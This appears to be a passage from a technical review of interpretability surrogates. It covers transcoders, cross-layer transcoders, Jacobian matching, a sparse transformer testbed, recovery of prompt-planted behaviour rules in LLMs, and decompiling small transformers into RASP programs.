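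This happens because the sparsity penalty favours solutions with fewer active features. The target's own solution needs three active features at p, while the datapoint feature is enough by itself. Olah argues that a transcoder can learn such a feature only if its training data repeats an input and its training penalises active features. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features appeared.

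To detect them, he measured the length of a feature's output at p in the direction of p, then subtracted the feature's largest effect on any one of the first three outputs. The datapoint feature outputs (1, 1, 1), which has a length of √3 in that direction, so it scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. A correct feature outputs (1, 0, 0) and would score 0.58 − 1, which is negative and therefore counts as zero.

One counterexample proves that a transcoder can contain a mechanism its target lacks, even when it replaces a single layer and has the right layout. The example doesn't show how often this happens. Language models probably memorise some of their training text, and a datapoint feature would be correct for that text. Olah could tell that the datapoint feature in this experiment was false only because he knew the target's formula.

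### Comparing Jacobians

At p, both models output the same numbers, but their Jacobians, which tabulate the effect of nudging each input, differ. For the first three numbers at p, with the simple values above, the two tables are:

| Output | Target: x₁ | Target: x₂ | Target: x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | Transcoder: x₂ | Transcoder: x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
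| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the target's outputs depends on its own input alone. Each of the transcoder's outputs depends equally on all three.

The Jacobian of a ReLU layer reflects its mechanism because it is a sum over the active neurons:

J(x) = Σ dₙeₙᵀ

where eₙ holds neuron n's incoming weights and dₙ is the vector it adds to the output. The entry of dₙeₙᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th number of dₙ times the j-th number of eₙ. At p, the target has three active neurons, and each contributes a single 1 on the diagonal. The transcoder has one active feature, with p as both vectors, and it fills all nine cells. Reordering or rescaling the neurons leaves the sum unchanged.

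This led Olah to propose Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating the full penalty for a language model would take a great deal of computation, because a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has a Jacobian with 16 million entries, and the Jacobian is different for every token.

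Software can instead multiply both Jacobians by a random vector v and compare the results, which takes much less work because it never writes out either table. On average, this gives the same answer. Suppose each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1. In the example, the squared difference is 12 if all three signs agree and 4 if they don't. All three signs agree in two of the eight possible vectors, so the average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6.

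When Olah added this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared. The features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

Olah describes some of the method's limits. Training could produce transcoder features with large weights and very negative biases, which adjust the Jacobian but compute little. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.9) has an activation of only 0.1 at x = 1, so a penalty on activation size barely affects it, but its slope there is 100. To discourage such features, Olah proposes a penalty that comes closer to counting active features, such as the tanh penalty used for CLTs.

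A perfect match to the model's Jacobian may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, activating that feature produces one large component in the Jacobian and nine small ones. Olah regards the small ones as side effects that a transcoder shouldn't copy, so someone has to decide how close the match needs to be. Also, if a transcoder is trained to match the Jacobian, a good match is no longer independent evidence that the transcoder is faithful.

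Olah tried the method only on toy problems. Its relevance to real models depends partly on how much their Jacobians differ from those of their transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a measurable difference in the Gemma 3 models.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step

The absolute-value target has only one layer, so it can't reveal mistakes about how layers depend on each other. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) tests for such mistakes using a two-layer network with hand-set weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false.

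The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input 1, −1, 1, −1, the neurons e and g are 1 and the others in the first layer are 0, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and the answer is true. If d changes to 1, g and i both fall to 0. The network keeps all nine values in separate directions of the residual stream, so a researcher can change one without disturbing the rest.

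Four two-valued inputs give 16 cases. Lange and colleagues trained a per-layer transcoder and a cross-layer transcoder on all of them, and both reconstructed the layers' outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder also reproduced the model's steps. Its second-layer features took input only from e, f, g and h, and were active only when the answer was true.

The CLT had 32 features available in each layer but used none in the second. Eight first-layer features produced all of its output, working as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detect that a pair matches and cancel the values that should be zero. One feature is active when the answer is true, and two or three when it is false.

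The CLT's diagram shows the inputs producing the intermediate values and, separately, the answer, whereas the target computes the answer from the intermediate values. Lange and colleagues point out that cutting the connection between the target's layers stops it from computing the answer.

An intervention would expose the error. If we use the input 1, −1, 1, −1 again and set e to 0 after the first layer, the target computes i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The CLT's first layer has already written 1 for i, so the CLT still outputs true unless the change activates one of the unused second-layer features.

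The CLT's outputs are correct on all 16 inputs, so no test on those inputs could reveal this. A commenter suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1, where the lookup table would probably fail. Lange agreed that a faithful surrogate should behave like its target on such inputs, and thought the same test might be possible in real language models.

Another commenter asked whether the missing step matters, given that a single layer can compute the whole function. Lange replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps. This answer seems right, because a CLT's main output is a diagram of steps.

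### Why training favours the shortcut

A CLT is meant to represent a feature once when several layers strengthen it. In a multi-step computation, by contrast, a later layer transforms what an earlier one produced. The training loss has no term that distinguishes the two cases. It penalizes inaccurate outputs and active features, and a feature that writes directly to a later layer can reduce both penalties.

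The sparsity penalty is smaller when one feature writes to several layers than when separate features each write to one, because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has length √N. If N separate features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to N. With four layers, the length is 2 for the single feature and 4 in total for the separate features.

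The tanh in the penalty widens the difference. With all the constants and activations set to 1, a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76. Writing to three more layers raises the penalty to tanh(2) = 0.96, whereas adding three more single-layer features would raise the total to 3.05.

The same arithmetic applies to the Boolean network if we ignore the rescaling of its values during training. When e, g and i are all 1, a two-step surrogate can use one feature to write e and g, with a decoder of length √2, and a second-layer feature to write i, with a decoder of length 1. Their total tanh penalty is 0.89 + 0.76 = 1.65. The shortcut writes all three values with one feature, whose decoder has length √3, and its penalty is 0.94. Both surrogates are perfectly accurate, so training favours the shortcut.

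Some CLTs control sparsity by keeping a fixed number of features active instead of using a penalty. Extra decoders then cost nothing. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, describe a version that pools the features of all layers and keeps those with the highest scores at each token. The score is

s = max(z, 0) · ‖[w_l; w_{l+1}; …; w_L]‖

where z is the feature's value before selection and the w's are its decoder vectors for its own layer l and every later layer up to the last, L. By this formula, an additional decoder vector actually raises a feature's score and makes it more likely to be selected.

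Zhuo and colleagues trained this kind of CLT on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with 360 active features per token. Layer 16 received the most features, 14.4 on average, while the last layer received only 0.9. Layer 3 received 13.8, almost as many as layer 16, even though the first few layers were much easier to reconstruct. When every layer had ten active features, 5% to 12% of the variation in the first few layers' outputs remained unexplained, compared with over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

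They consider the large share for early layers consistent with the argument about low-penalty decoders. Lange and colleagues also found that CLTs for GPT-2 and Gemma relied heavily on early layers. But this pattern doesn't prove that the surrogates skip steps, because early features that later layers merely strengthen would write to many layers too.

Lange and colleagues recommend cutting the feature's connection between layers in the target model to test whether the layers only strengthen the same feature or a later layer transforms the earlier result. The behaviour should survive the cut in the first case and break in the second.

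### Could a lookup table work in a larger model?

The toy network may exaggerate the problem because it is so small. A lookup table needs a feature for each combination that makes the answer true, and the number of combinations doubles with every pair added. With two pairs, the table needs 4 features and the two-step circuit needs 5 neurons, so the table is no larger. With ten pairs, the table needs 1,024 features, while the circuit needs only 21 neurons.

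Lange and colleagues accept that richer tasks may make lookup tables impractical and force a CLT to represent the real steps. But they argue that a CLT can still favour shortcuts, because extra decoder vectors add almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty counts only active features, and a large lookup table can have very few active at a time. The total number of features still limits the table's size, but CLTs for language models have millions. A shortcut may therefore be practical for common phrases but not for tasks with many possible inputs, such as long arithmetic. The toy experiment also had no attention layers, so it can't show whether a CLT would skip steps that move information between tokens.

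Lange and colleagues propose several changes to CLTs, which they had not yet systematically tested:

- adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that writing to N layers costs about N instead of √N;
- letting features write only to the next few layers;
- penalising large differences in the number of active features between layers;
- rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons.

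They think the first is the most promising, but it may not be enough if the sum stays inside the tanh function. In the Boolean example, the shortcut's length would rise from 1.73 to 2.41, the same as the two-step solution's. Its penalty would rise only from 0.94 to 0.98, still far below the two-step solution's 1.65. A reader who tried adding the lengths separately in CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers.

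Limiting features to the next five layers would also save computation. A CLT for an 80-layer model needs 3,240 decoder matrices if every layer can write to all later ones, and about 400 with the limit. The limit would prevent long jumps, but not the shortcut in the Boolean network, whose two layers are adjacent. Evening out the number of active features could produce spurious features for a layer that does very little.

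### A language model with readable neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model that, unlike hand-built networks, processes language. They designed its neurons to be easy to interpret. The model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token contribute to the layer's output. That output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

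As a test of whether the neurons were readable, another language model described 100 of them from the texts that activated them most, then used the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate them. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. One neuron responds to the moral at the end of a story, as in "learned a lesson".

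Small groups of neurons also accounted for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. When every neuron outside a group of 11 was set to zero, the model still gave "eat" 95% of that probability.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder would recover the neurons of the middle layer. Each had 8,192 features, with eight active at a time, like the layer. The sparse autoencoder was trained to reconstruct the layer's output from the output itself, and the transcoder was trained to predict it from the layer's input.

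They scored the results by comparing directions. Every true neuron has a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active. For each one, they found the learned decoder vector with the most similar direction and then averaged the similarities:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

where uᵢ is the value vector of neuron i, rⱼ is the decoder vector of feature j, and N is the number of neurons. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

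The transcoder scored 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also lower, about 1% compared with 3.8%. Its lead did not depend on sharing the layer's activation rule. In four variations with other activation rules or numbers of active features, the transcoder scored between 0.559 and 0.720 and the sparse autoencoder between 0.365 and 0.469.

This is surprising because the sparse autoencoder has the easier task of reproducing its own input. The true value vectors were a possible solution, but it learned other vectors that also fit the outputs well. The transcoder has to learn when to add each vector as well as which vectors to add, and this seems to have ruled out many of the wrong solutions. The result supports Olah's argument that having to reproduce a layer's computation limits how much a surrogate can differ from it.

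The transcoder's units still differed noticeably from the layer's neurons, even though it had the right number of features, the right activation rule and an error of only 1% in reproducing the layer's outputs. Its cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, while 8,192 random directions in a space of this size would score about 0.24. It did worse on the key vectors, which determine when each neuron is active, scoring 0.564.

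Part of the gap may come from rarely active neurons. The score counts every neuron equally, while the reconstruction error mostly reflects neurons that are active often, so the transcoder could have recovered those well and missed many others. The score can also be too generous because it matches key vectors and value vectors separately. A neuron's key vector may best match one feature and its value vector another, but a faithful feature would need to match both.

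A further experiment shows that two layers can give similar outputs but differ greatly inside. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with an error of 7.8%. Each of its neurons mixed roughly 150 of the original neurons. One combined neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. The imitation occupies the same place in the architecture and predicts the layer's output fairly well, but its neurons would be a poor guide to those in the original.

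The testbed shows that transcoders recover a layer's units better than sparse autoencoders do when the layer has sparse, readable units. Ordinary language models may not have such units. A single feature may involve many neurons, and there may be no list of correct vectors to recover. The comparison covers one layer at a time, so it doesn't show whether transcoders connect features correctly across layers.

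### Rules planted in language models

Black-box surrogates have no internal parts to compare with a target's neurons, but researchers can test whether a surrogate recovers a known rule of behaviour. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted such rules in three GPT models and two Llama models by adding instructions to some of their prompts.

The models wrote explanations of thousands of topics in climate, health and gender equality. Beforehand, each model had rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or interdisciplinary it was. A separate program used these ratings to decide which instruction to add. There were three sets of rules:

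- The first asked for a single sentence if a topic's commonality was 4 or less, and for several paragraphs otherwise.
- The second asked for several paragraphs if commonality was 2 or less and positivity was at least 3. If positivity was 4 or more, it also asked for a subjective, negative tone.
- The third added convoluted language to the second whenever the interdisciplinarity rating was 1, 3 or 5.

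For example, under the first set, a model such as GPT-4o that rated "Air Pollution" 5 for commonality would be told to write at length. Sovrano then scored each explanation on measures including length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity. Counting each effect on each measure separately gave 14 planted rules per model, or 70 in total.

The surrogates had to find these rules from the ratings and the measurements alone. One was an ordinary decision tree. Another was RuleFit, which trains many small trees, turns their branches into if-then rules, and uses lasso to keep the most useful ones. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, adds SHAP, a technique that estimates each property's average contribution to the output. RuleSHAP uses these estimates first to make the trees split more often on important properties, and then to make lasso favour rules that contain those properties.

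Sovrano first counted how often the top-ranked rule was exactly the planted one, with the same properties and equivalent thresholds. RuleSHAP succeeded for 57% of the rules and RuleFit for 31%. The decision trees never did. The averages across the five models varied with the type of rule:

| Set of planted rules | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Commonality only | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Commonality and positivity | 0.32 | 0.72 |
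| The same, plus interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The last set is hard partly because its condition includes 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 and 4, while each extracted rule describes a single unbroken range.

In a successful case, the top rule for length predicted longer explanations from GPT-4o for topics with low commonality and at least medium positivity, which matches the planted condition. But the methods also produced many other rules. RuleSHAP returned 2,316 for GPT-4o across all the measurements, and someone who didn't know the planted conditions would have to decide how far down the ranking to trust them.

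Sovrano also checked whether the top-ranked rule, whatever its wording, picked out the same topics as the planted one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The median score was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit.

The two methods therefore found the affected cases almost equally well, although RuleSHAP recovered the exact rule nearly twice as often. A rule can use the wrong properties and still select mostly the right topics. For example, if uncommon topics were nearly always technical, a rule based on how technical a topic is would select almost the same cases as one based on how common it is. The two would differ only on uncommon topics that were not technical. So high prediction fidelity is weak evidence for a particular rule, even when the true mechanism is a short if-then rule.

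The surrogates had an advantage in this test because Sovrano gave them the 11 properties, including all three that appeared in the planted rules. An auditor who doesn't know which properties a model responds to might leave out one that matters, and no rule extractor could then recover the correct rule.

The planted rules also belong to the whole system, not to the language model's internal computation. The separate program checked the ratings, and the model received only the resulting instruction. A surrogate that recovers "long if uncommon and positive" correctly describes the system's behavior, but a researcher who looked inside the model might find only the steps that follow an instruction to write at length, with no check of commonality or positivity.

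Sovrano does not claim to identify mechanisms in the weights. He also applied RuleSHAP to models without planted instructions and found, for instance, that several wrote more simply about common topics. For Llama-3.1-8B, the extracted rules correctly predicted the direction of such effects for 97% of new topics on average. Because these models have no planted rules to check against, he recommends treating the extracted rules as hypotheses and testing them with targeted changes to the prompts.

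## Surrogates of small trained transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Small transformers trained on formal tasks, such as sorting numbers or closing brackets, fall between hand-built networks and full language models. Training sets their weights, so nobody knows their mechanism in advance. But researchers know which algorithms would solve the task, and they can generate as many unfamiliar inputs as they like. This lets them fit a surrogate to one kind of input and test it on another.

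### Nested brackets in four dimensions

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran this kind of test on transformers that complete nested brackets. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")", because "[" is already closed. Each model had two layers with one attention head per layer, and learned from 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

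An attention head calculates a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position up to it. The dot product of the query and each key gives that position's score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. In these models, the first layer seemed to calculate the nesting depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer attended to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In "([]" the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so the second layer would attend to "(".

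Friedman and colleagues built surrogates by simplifying the second layer's head and leaving the rest of the target unchanged. In one version, they recorded the head's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions in which these varied most. In another, they sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. A third version, one-hot attention, left the keys and queries unchanged but gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

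The target's keys and queries have 32 dimensions. A surrogate that kept only four of them matched nearly 100% of the target's predictions on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On sequences with new patterns, the target remained almost perfect, but the surrogate's predictions diverged considerably from it. Anyone relying on the surrogate would have underestimated how well the target generalises.

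Almost every pattern in a fresh sample from the training distribution is new, because so many patterns are possible. Results on such a sample were nearly identical to those on the longer new patterns. The familiar patterns were unusual because none was longer than 30 tokens. The four-dimensional surrogate therefore matched the target on a set of short sequences but failed on ordinary ones.

The surrogate with one-hot attention matched the target on both familiar and new patterns, but not on sequences nested more than ten deep. On those, the target was about 75% accurate and the surrogate did slightly better. The target sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still made a mistake because it gave too much to others. One-hot attention keeps only the largest attention weight, so the surrogate avoids some of these mistakes.

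An eight-dimensional surrogate gives some idea of what the simplification loses. At depths seen in training, when they made mistakes, both the target and the surrogate tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low. This fits the finding that one of the strongest directions in the keys and queries shows whether the depth is odd or even. But at depths 11 and 12, the surrogate did poorly in cases that the target got right.

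Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations. The sequences used to fit the surrogate had no deep nesting, so the fit may have discarded directions that only matter at greater depths. Or some directions may vary little but still matter in difficult cases. The first explanation can't account for the failures on new patterns, because those sequences came from the same distribution as the ones used for fitting. Directions that vary little but matter in difficult cases are therefore probably at least part of the cause.

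### Code in unfamiliar programming languages

The same gap appeared in larger models trained on real code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers, with four attention heads per layer, to predict the next character of Java functions. They then reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and checked how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. It was not noticeably lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because the surrounding code often reveals which bracket comes next.

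The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. One head stood out because, when the researchers kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed. The model in the "Aunt Sally" example predicts "Sally" this way.

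Not every change of input produced a gap. On a task that translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the surrogates did as well on instructions with a verb that had appeared only on its own in training as on familiar instructions. For longer instructions, there was a small gap.

These surrogates copy nearly all of the target model, including its weights, and simplify only one attention head. Even so, close agreement with the target on familiar inputs did not reliably predict agreement on unfamiliar ones. Keeping more dimensions would narrow the gap between the two, but a test on familiar inputs can't show how many are enough. Simplifying many heads at once might widen the gap, a question Friedman and colleagues left for later work.

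### From an attention head to lines of code

Another approach starts with an exact copy of the target and simplifies it step by step. It uses RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate the parts of a transformer. Researchers had conjectured that transformers trained on short inputs also handle longer ones when a short RASP program can solve the task. They could already compile RASP programs into transformer weights, but had no general way to turn the weights of an ordinarily trained transformer into a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) provides such a method, using a dialect called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP).

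A D-RASP program begins with two variables, "token" and "pos". At each position, "token" holds a list with a 1 for the token there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and "pos" encodes the position's number in the same way. A GPT-2-style transformer begins by adding a learned vector for the token to a learned vector for its position. Its initial residual stream at position i is therefore E·token(i) + P·pos(i), where E and P are tables of these learned vectors.

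An attention head multiplies this sum by a matrix Q to get the query and by a matrix K to get the key. The score that position i gives to position s is the dot product of the two, and multiplying it out gives four terms:

score(i, s) = token(i)ᵀ A₁ token(s) + token(i)ᵀ A₂ pos(s) + pos(i)ᵀ A₃ token(s) + pos(i)ᵀ A₄ pos(s)

Here A₁ = EᵀQᵀKE, and the other three tables have P in place of one or both of the E's. Each term becomes one "select" line in the program. Because token(i) and token(s) each contain a single 1, the first term is the entry of A₁ in the row for the current token and the column for the other token.

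An "aggregate" line then applies softmax to the scores and takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is "c a b", the current token is "b", and the only nonzero entry in the tables is a 2 in the row for "b" and the column for "a". The weight on "a" is e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or about 0.79, and "b" and "c" get about 0.11 each. If the line averages the token variable, the result lists how much attention each token received. A second aggregate line averages the positions in the same way.

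One head in the first layer becomes four select lines and two aggregate lines. An MLP layer becomes an "element-wise operation", a function applied at each position separately. "Project" lines convert the variables into scores for the next token. A transformer with one layer and one head takes 13 lines. The translation is easier to read than the weights because the rows and columns of its tables correspond to tokens and positions, whereas the numbers in a query or key vector have no labels.

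### The exact translation and its size

Huang and colleagues proved that if a GPT-2-style transformer meets one condition, its weights can be translated directly into a D-RASP program that gives the same output for every input. The two also agree internally, since the residual stream at every layer is a fixed linear combination of the program's variables. Because the program performs the same computation as the transformer, it is a much closer match than a transcoder.

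The condition concerns layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the numbers in a vector and divides by their standard deviation. The division is the problem, since the standard deviation changes with the input. The theorem requires that a constant can replace it:

(x − x̄) · γ / √(σ²(x) + ε) + β  →  (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

where x̄ is the average, σ² is the variance, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and γ, γ′ and β are constants. For example, normalisation turns both (2, −2) and (4, −4) into (1, −1), if γ is 1 and β is 0. With a constant γ′ of 1/3, the results are (0.67, −0.67) and (1.33, −1.33). This may not matter if the model only uses the signs, but it will if later layers depend on the exact values.

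An exact program is often far too long to read. A head in a later layer takes as input everything that earlier heads and MLP layers have added to the residual stream, and the program gives each route through the heads its own variable. With four heads, each layer keeps every existing variable and adds four averaged versions of it, one per head, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP layer into separate functions, one for each variable, which doubles the number. The total therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 over four layers.

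The number of select lines grows even faster, because any variable can supply the query and any can supply the key. In the fourth layer, each head needs a line for each of 2,000 × 2,000 pairs, so the four heads need 16 million lines. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a model with one layer and four heads. Splitting the MLP layers is only an approximation, and by the paper's formula the four-layer program would still have about 332,000 lines without the split.

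### Pruning and simple replacements

Huang and colleagues give up exactness to get a readable program. They first remove connections between whole heads and MLP layers. Each connection stands for many lines of the program, so removing some at this stage means they never have to write out the full program. They then remove individual routes and finally individual select lines.

Each connection has a gate that training can open or close. The training loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the pruned model's predicted probabilities are from the original's, plus a penalty for every open gate. When a gate closes, a constant replaces the value that used to pass through it. Training also chooses these constants, and the ones that replace the division in layer normalisation, to keep the outputs close to the original model's.

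Huang and colleagues measure the result by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the target make the same prediction at every position that counts. They require at least 90%. This is strict because one different token makes the whole input a mismatch. A program that agreed with the target on 99.9% of tokens, with independent errors, would match on only about 90% of 100-token outputs.

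The next step is to replace the learned tables and functions with primitives, which are simple tables and functions from a library. One primitive table, written "k==q", selects tokens identical to the current one. Another, "k==q-1", selects the previous position. One primitive function replaces the largest number in a list with 1 and the others with 0. The software accepts a replacement if match accuracy stays high enough.

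The recovered program can be easy to read, as it is for a model trained to copy strings without repeated tokens. The first select line in that model's program uses "k==q-1", so each position stores the token before it. The second uses "k==q" to find the position whose stored token equals the current token, and the program outputs the token at that position. This is an induction head, which the software recovered without being set up to look for one.

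Across the published programs, simple primitives replaced only 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLP operations. The researchers pushed the entries of the remaining tables towards zero or whole numbers and studied them as heat maps. They interpreted the remaining functions from their outputs on sample inputs.

### A bracket checker in four lines

One of the shortest programs comes from a transformer with one layer and two heads. It was trained on sequences with a single type of bracket, nested at most four deep, and has to state which tokens may come next at every position. In simplified notation, the decompiled program is:

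1. a1 = aggregate(token)
2. scores = f(a1)
3. output = project(scores)
4. allowed = sigmoid(output)

Line 1 has no select operations, so every position gets equal weight and a1 holds each token's share of the sequence so far. Every sequence begins with a start marker, so after "(()" the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for "(" and 1/4 for ")".

Line 2 applies a learned function, f, to turn these shares into three scores. The score for "(" is positive if the share of "(" minus the share of ")" is less than four times the marker's share. The score for ")" is positive if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the score for ending the sequence is positive if their numbers are equal. In the example, 2/4 − 1/4 is less than 4 × 1/4, so another "(" may follow. A ")" may follow too, but the sequence can't end yet.

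The start marker lets the program enforce the depth limit using shares instead of counts. The marker appears exactly once, so its share equals that of a single token. After "((((", the shares are 4/5 for "(" and 1/5 for the marker. Since 4/5 is not less than 4 × 1/5, the program doesn't allow a fifth opening bracket.

Line 3 passes each score on to the token it belongs to. Line 4 converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, and a token is allowed if its number is above 0.5.

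The program's match accuracy is 0.99, but the rule for line 2 is a human interpretation. No primitive fitted that function, so Huang and colleagues inferred the rule from the function's outputs on sample inputs. Models trained with depth limits of 2 and 12 use more complicated versions of the algorithm, in which some heads weight opening and closing brackets unequally. Someone who guessed the algorithm from the task alone would probably have missed this.

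### Match accuracy by task

The table gives match accuracy for the algorithmic tasks, before and after the researchers replaced or simplified the remaining parts.

| Task | Layers, heads | After pruning | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common of two bits | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Most frequent letter | 1, 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Most frequent letter | 4, 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| More common bit in three interleaved strings | 2, 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
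| More common bit in three interleaved strings | 4, 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1, 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Counting from one number to another | 2, 4 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Sorting | 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Copying without repeated tokens | 2, 1 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Copying without repeated pairs of tokens | 2, 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Copying in reverse | 2, 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Copying in reverse | 4, 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

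A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as the nested brackets. Programs for nine formal languages ended between 0.98 and 1.00. Some of these programs are very simple. For strings of a's followed by b's, c's, d's and e's, the program is one table of which letters may follow which, plus a line that outputs the result.

Making the programs more readable usually reduced their accuracy only slightly. The two programs for the most frequent letter shrank to three lines, one from 56 and the other from more than 16 million. But two programs in the table fell below the 90% threshold in the last step. The one for interleaved strings gave a different output from its target model on a fifth of inputs, so its simple tables describe that model less well than the learned tables did.

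### Which models the method can decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised to the longer inputs. None did on addition, copying strings with repeated tokens, or telling whether the number of 1s is even. In the main comparison, the method decompiled every model that generalised and failed on every model that did not.

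Task and size alone don't explain the difference. Two models learned to copy strings without repeated tokens, and both were perfect on the training lengths. The model with two layers and one head was also 99% accurate on the longest inputs, and its program is the induction head described above. The model with four layers and four heads got none of the longest inputs right, and the method could not decompile it.

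The pattern was weaker for formal languages. Models for 14 of the 17 languages generalised, but the method could decompile only nine of them. It could not decompile any of the three that did not generalise. There were also exceptions among algorithmic models retrained from different random starting points. All ten models for copying strings without repeated pairs generalised, but the method could decompile only seven. None of the ten models for the interleaved strings met the 90% standard for generalisation, but the method decompiled two of them.

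### A tangled mechanism or a limited method?

Huang and colleagues take the method's failures on models that don't generalise as evidence that these transformers rely on tangled heuristics for which no short program exists. They accept that the method can also miss a short program that a model uses, for example when a constant can't replace the division in layer normalisation, but they consider this uncommon.

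The five formal-language models that generalised but couldn't be decompiled all failed at the normalisation step. One had learned brackets nested at most three deep, although the method succeeded for limits of 2, 4 and 12. A short program for this task exists, since the four-line bracket checker would solve it with the 4 changed to a 3, so the failure must come from how this particular model solves the task or from how the method treats normalisation. For another of the five, theory predicts failure, because a closely related dialect of RASP can't express the language that model learned.

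Huang and colleagues tested whether normalisation was the only obstacle by pruning the models that had failed while leaving their original normalisation in place. Most still needed a large share of their connections to match the original outputs. This supports the idea of a tangled mechanism, but the test measures simplicity by the number of connections between heads and MLP layers. A simple variable spread over many heads and layers would look complicated by that measure, just as the variables in Geiger and colleagues' shapes network could be seen only after a rotation.

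A model that doesn't generalise may also be hard to decompile because the program has to match its erratic outputs on long inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this on six models that were at least 99.4% accurate on the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. Three became decompilable when the program had to match the model only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. For the other three, match accuracy was still near zero after a constant replaced the division in normalisation.

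So in half of these cases the earlier failure came from requiring a match on long inputs, where the models themselves had broken down. In the other three, a tangled mechanism is a more plausible cause, though normalisation could also be responsible. Programs fitted only to short inputs also can't explain why a model fails on long ones, because they stop matching it there.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training text is so varied, but they suggest that the model may contain short subprograms for particular tasks. Their main example is induction heads, which researchers have found in real language models.

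### What a match in outputs leaves untested

Huang and colleagues pruned each surrogate program on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths above 50 that were unfamiliar to its target. They measured match accuracy on new random inputs from the same range, so the high scores don't show that a program would keep matching its target out of distribution, where the surrogates of Friedman and colleagues failed. For the models that generalise, a harder test would be to prune on inputs of up to 50 tokens and compare outputs on longer ones.

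The programs have one advantage in such a test, because a few lines that apply equally at every position leave little room for memorising particular sequences, unlike the thousands or millions of features in a transcoder. But some programs still contain large learned tables, such as the one for sorting, which has a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers.

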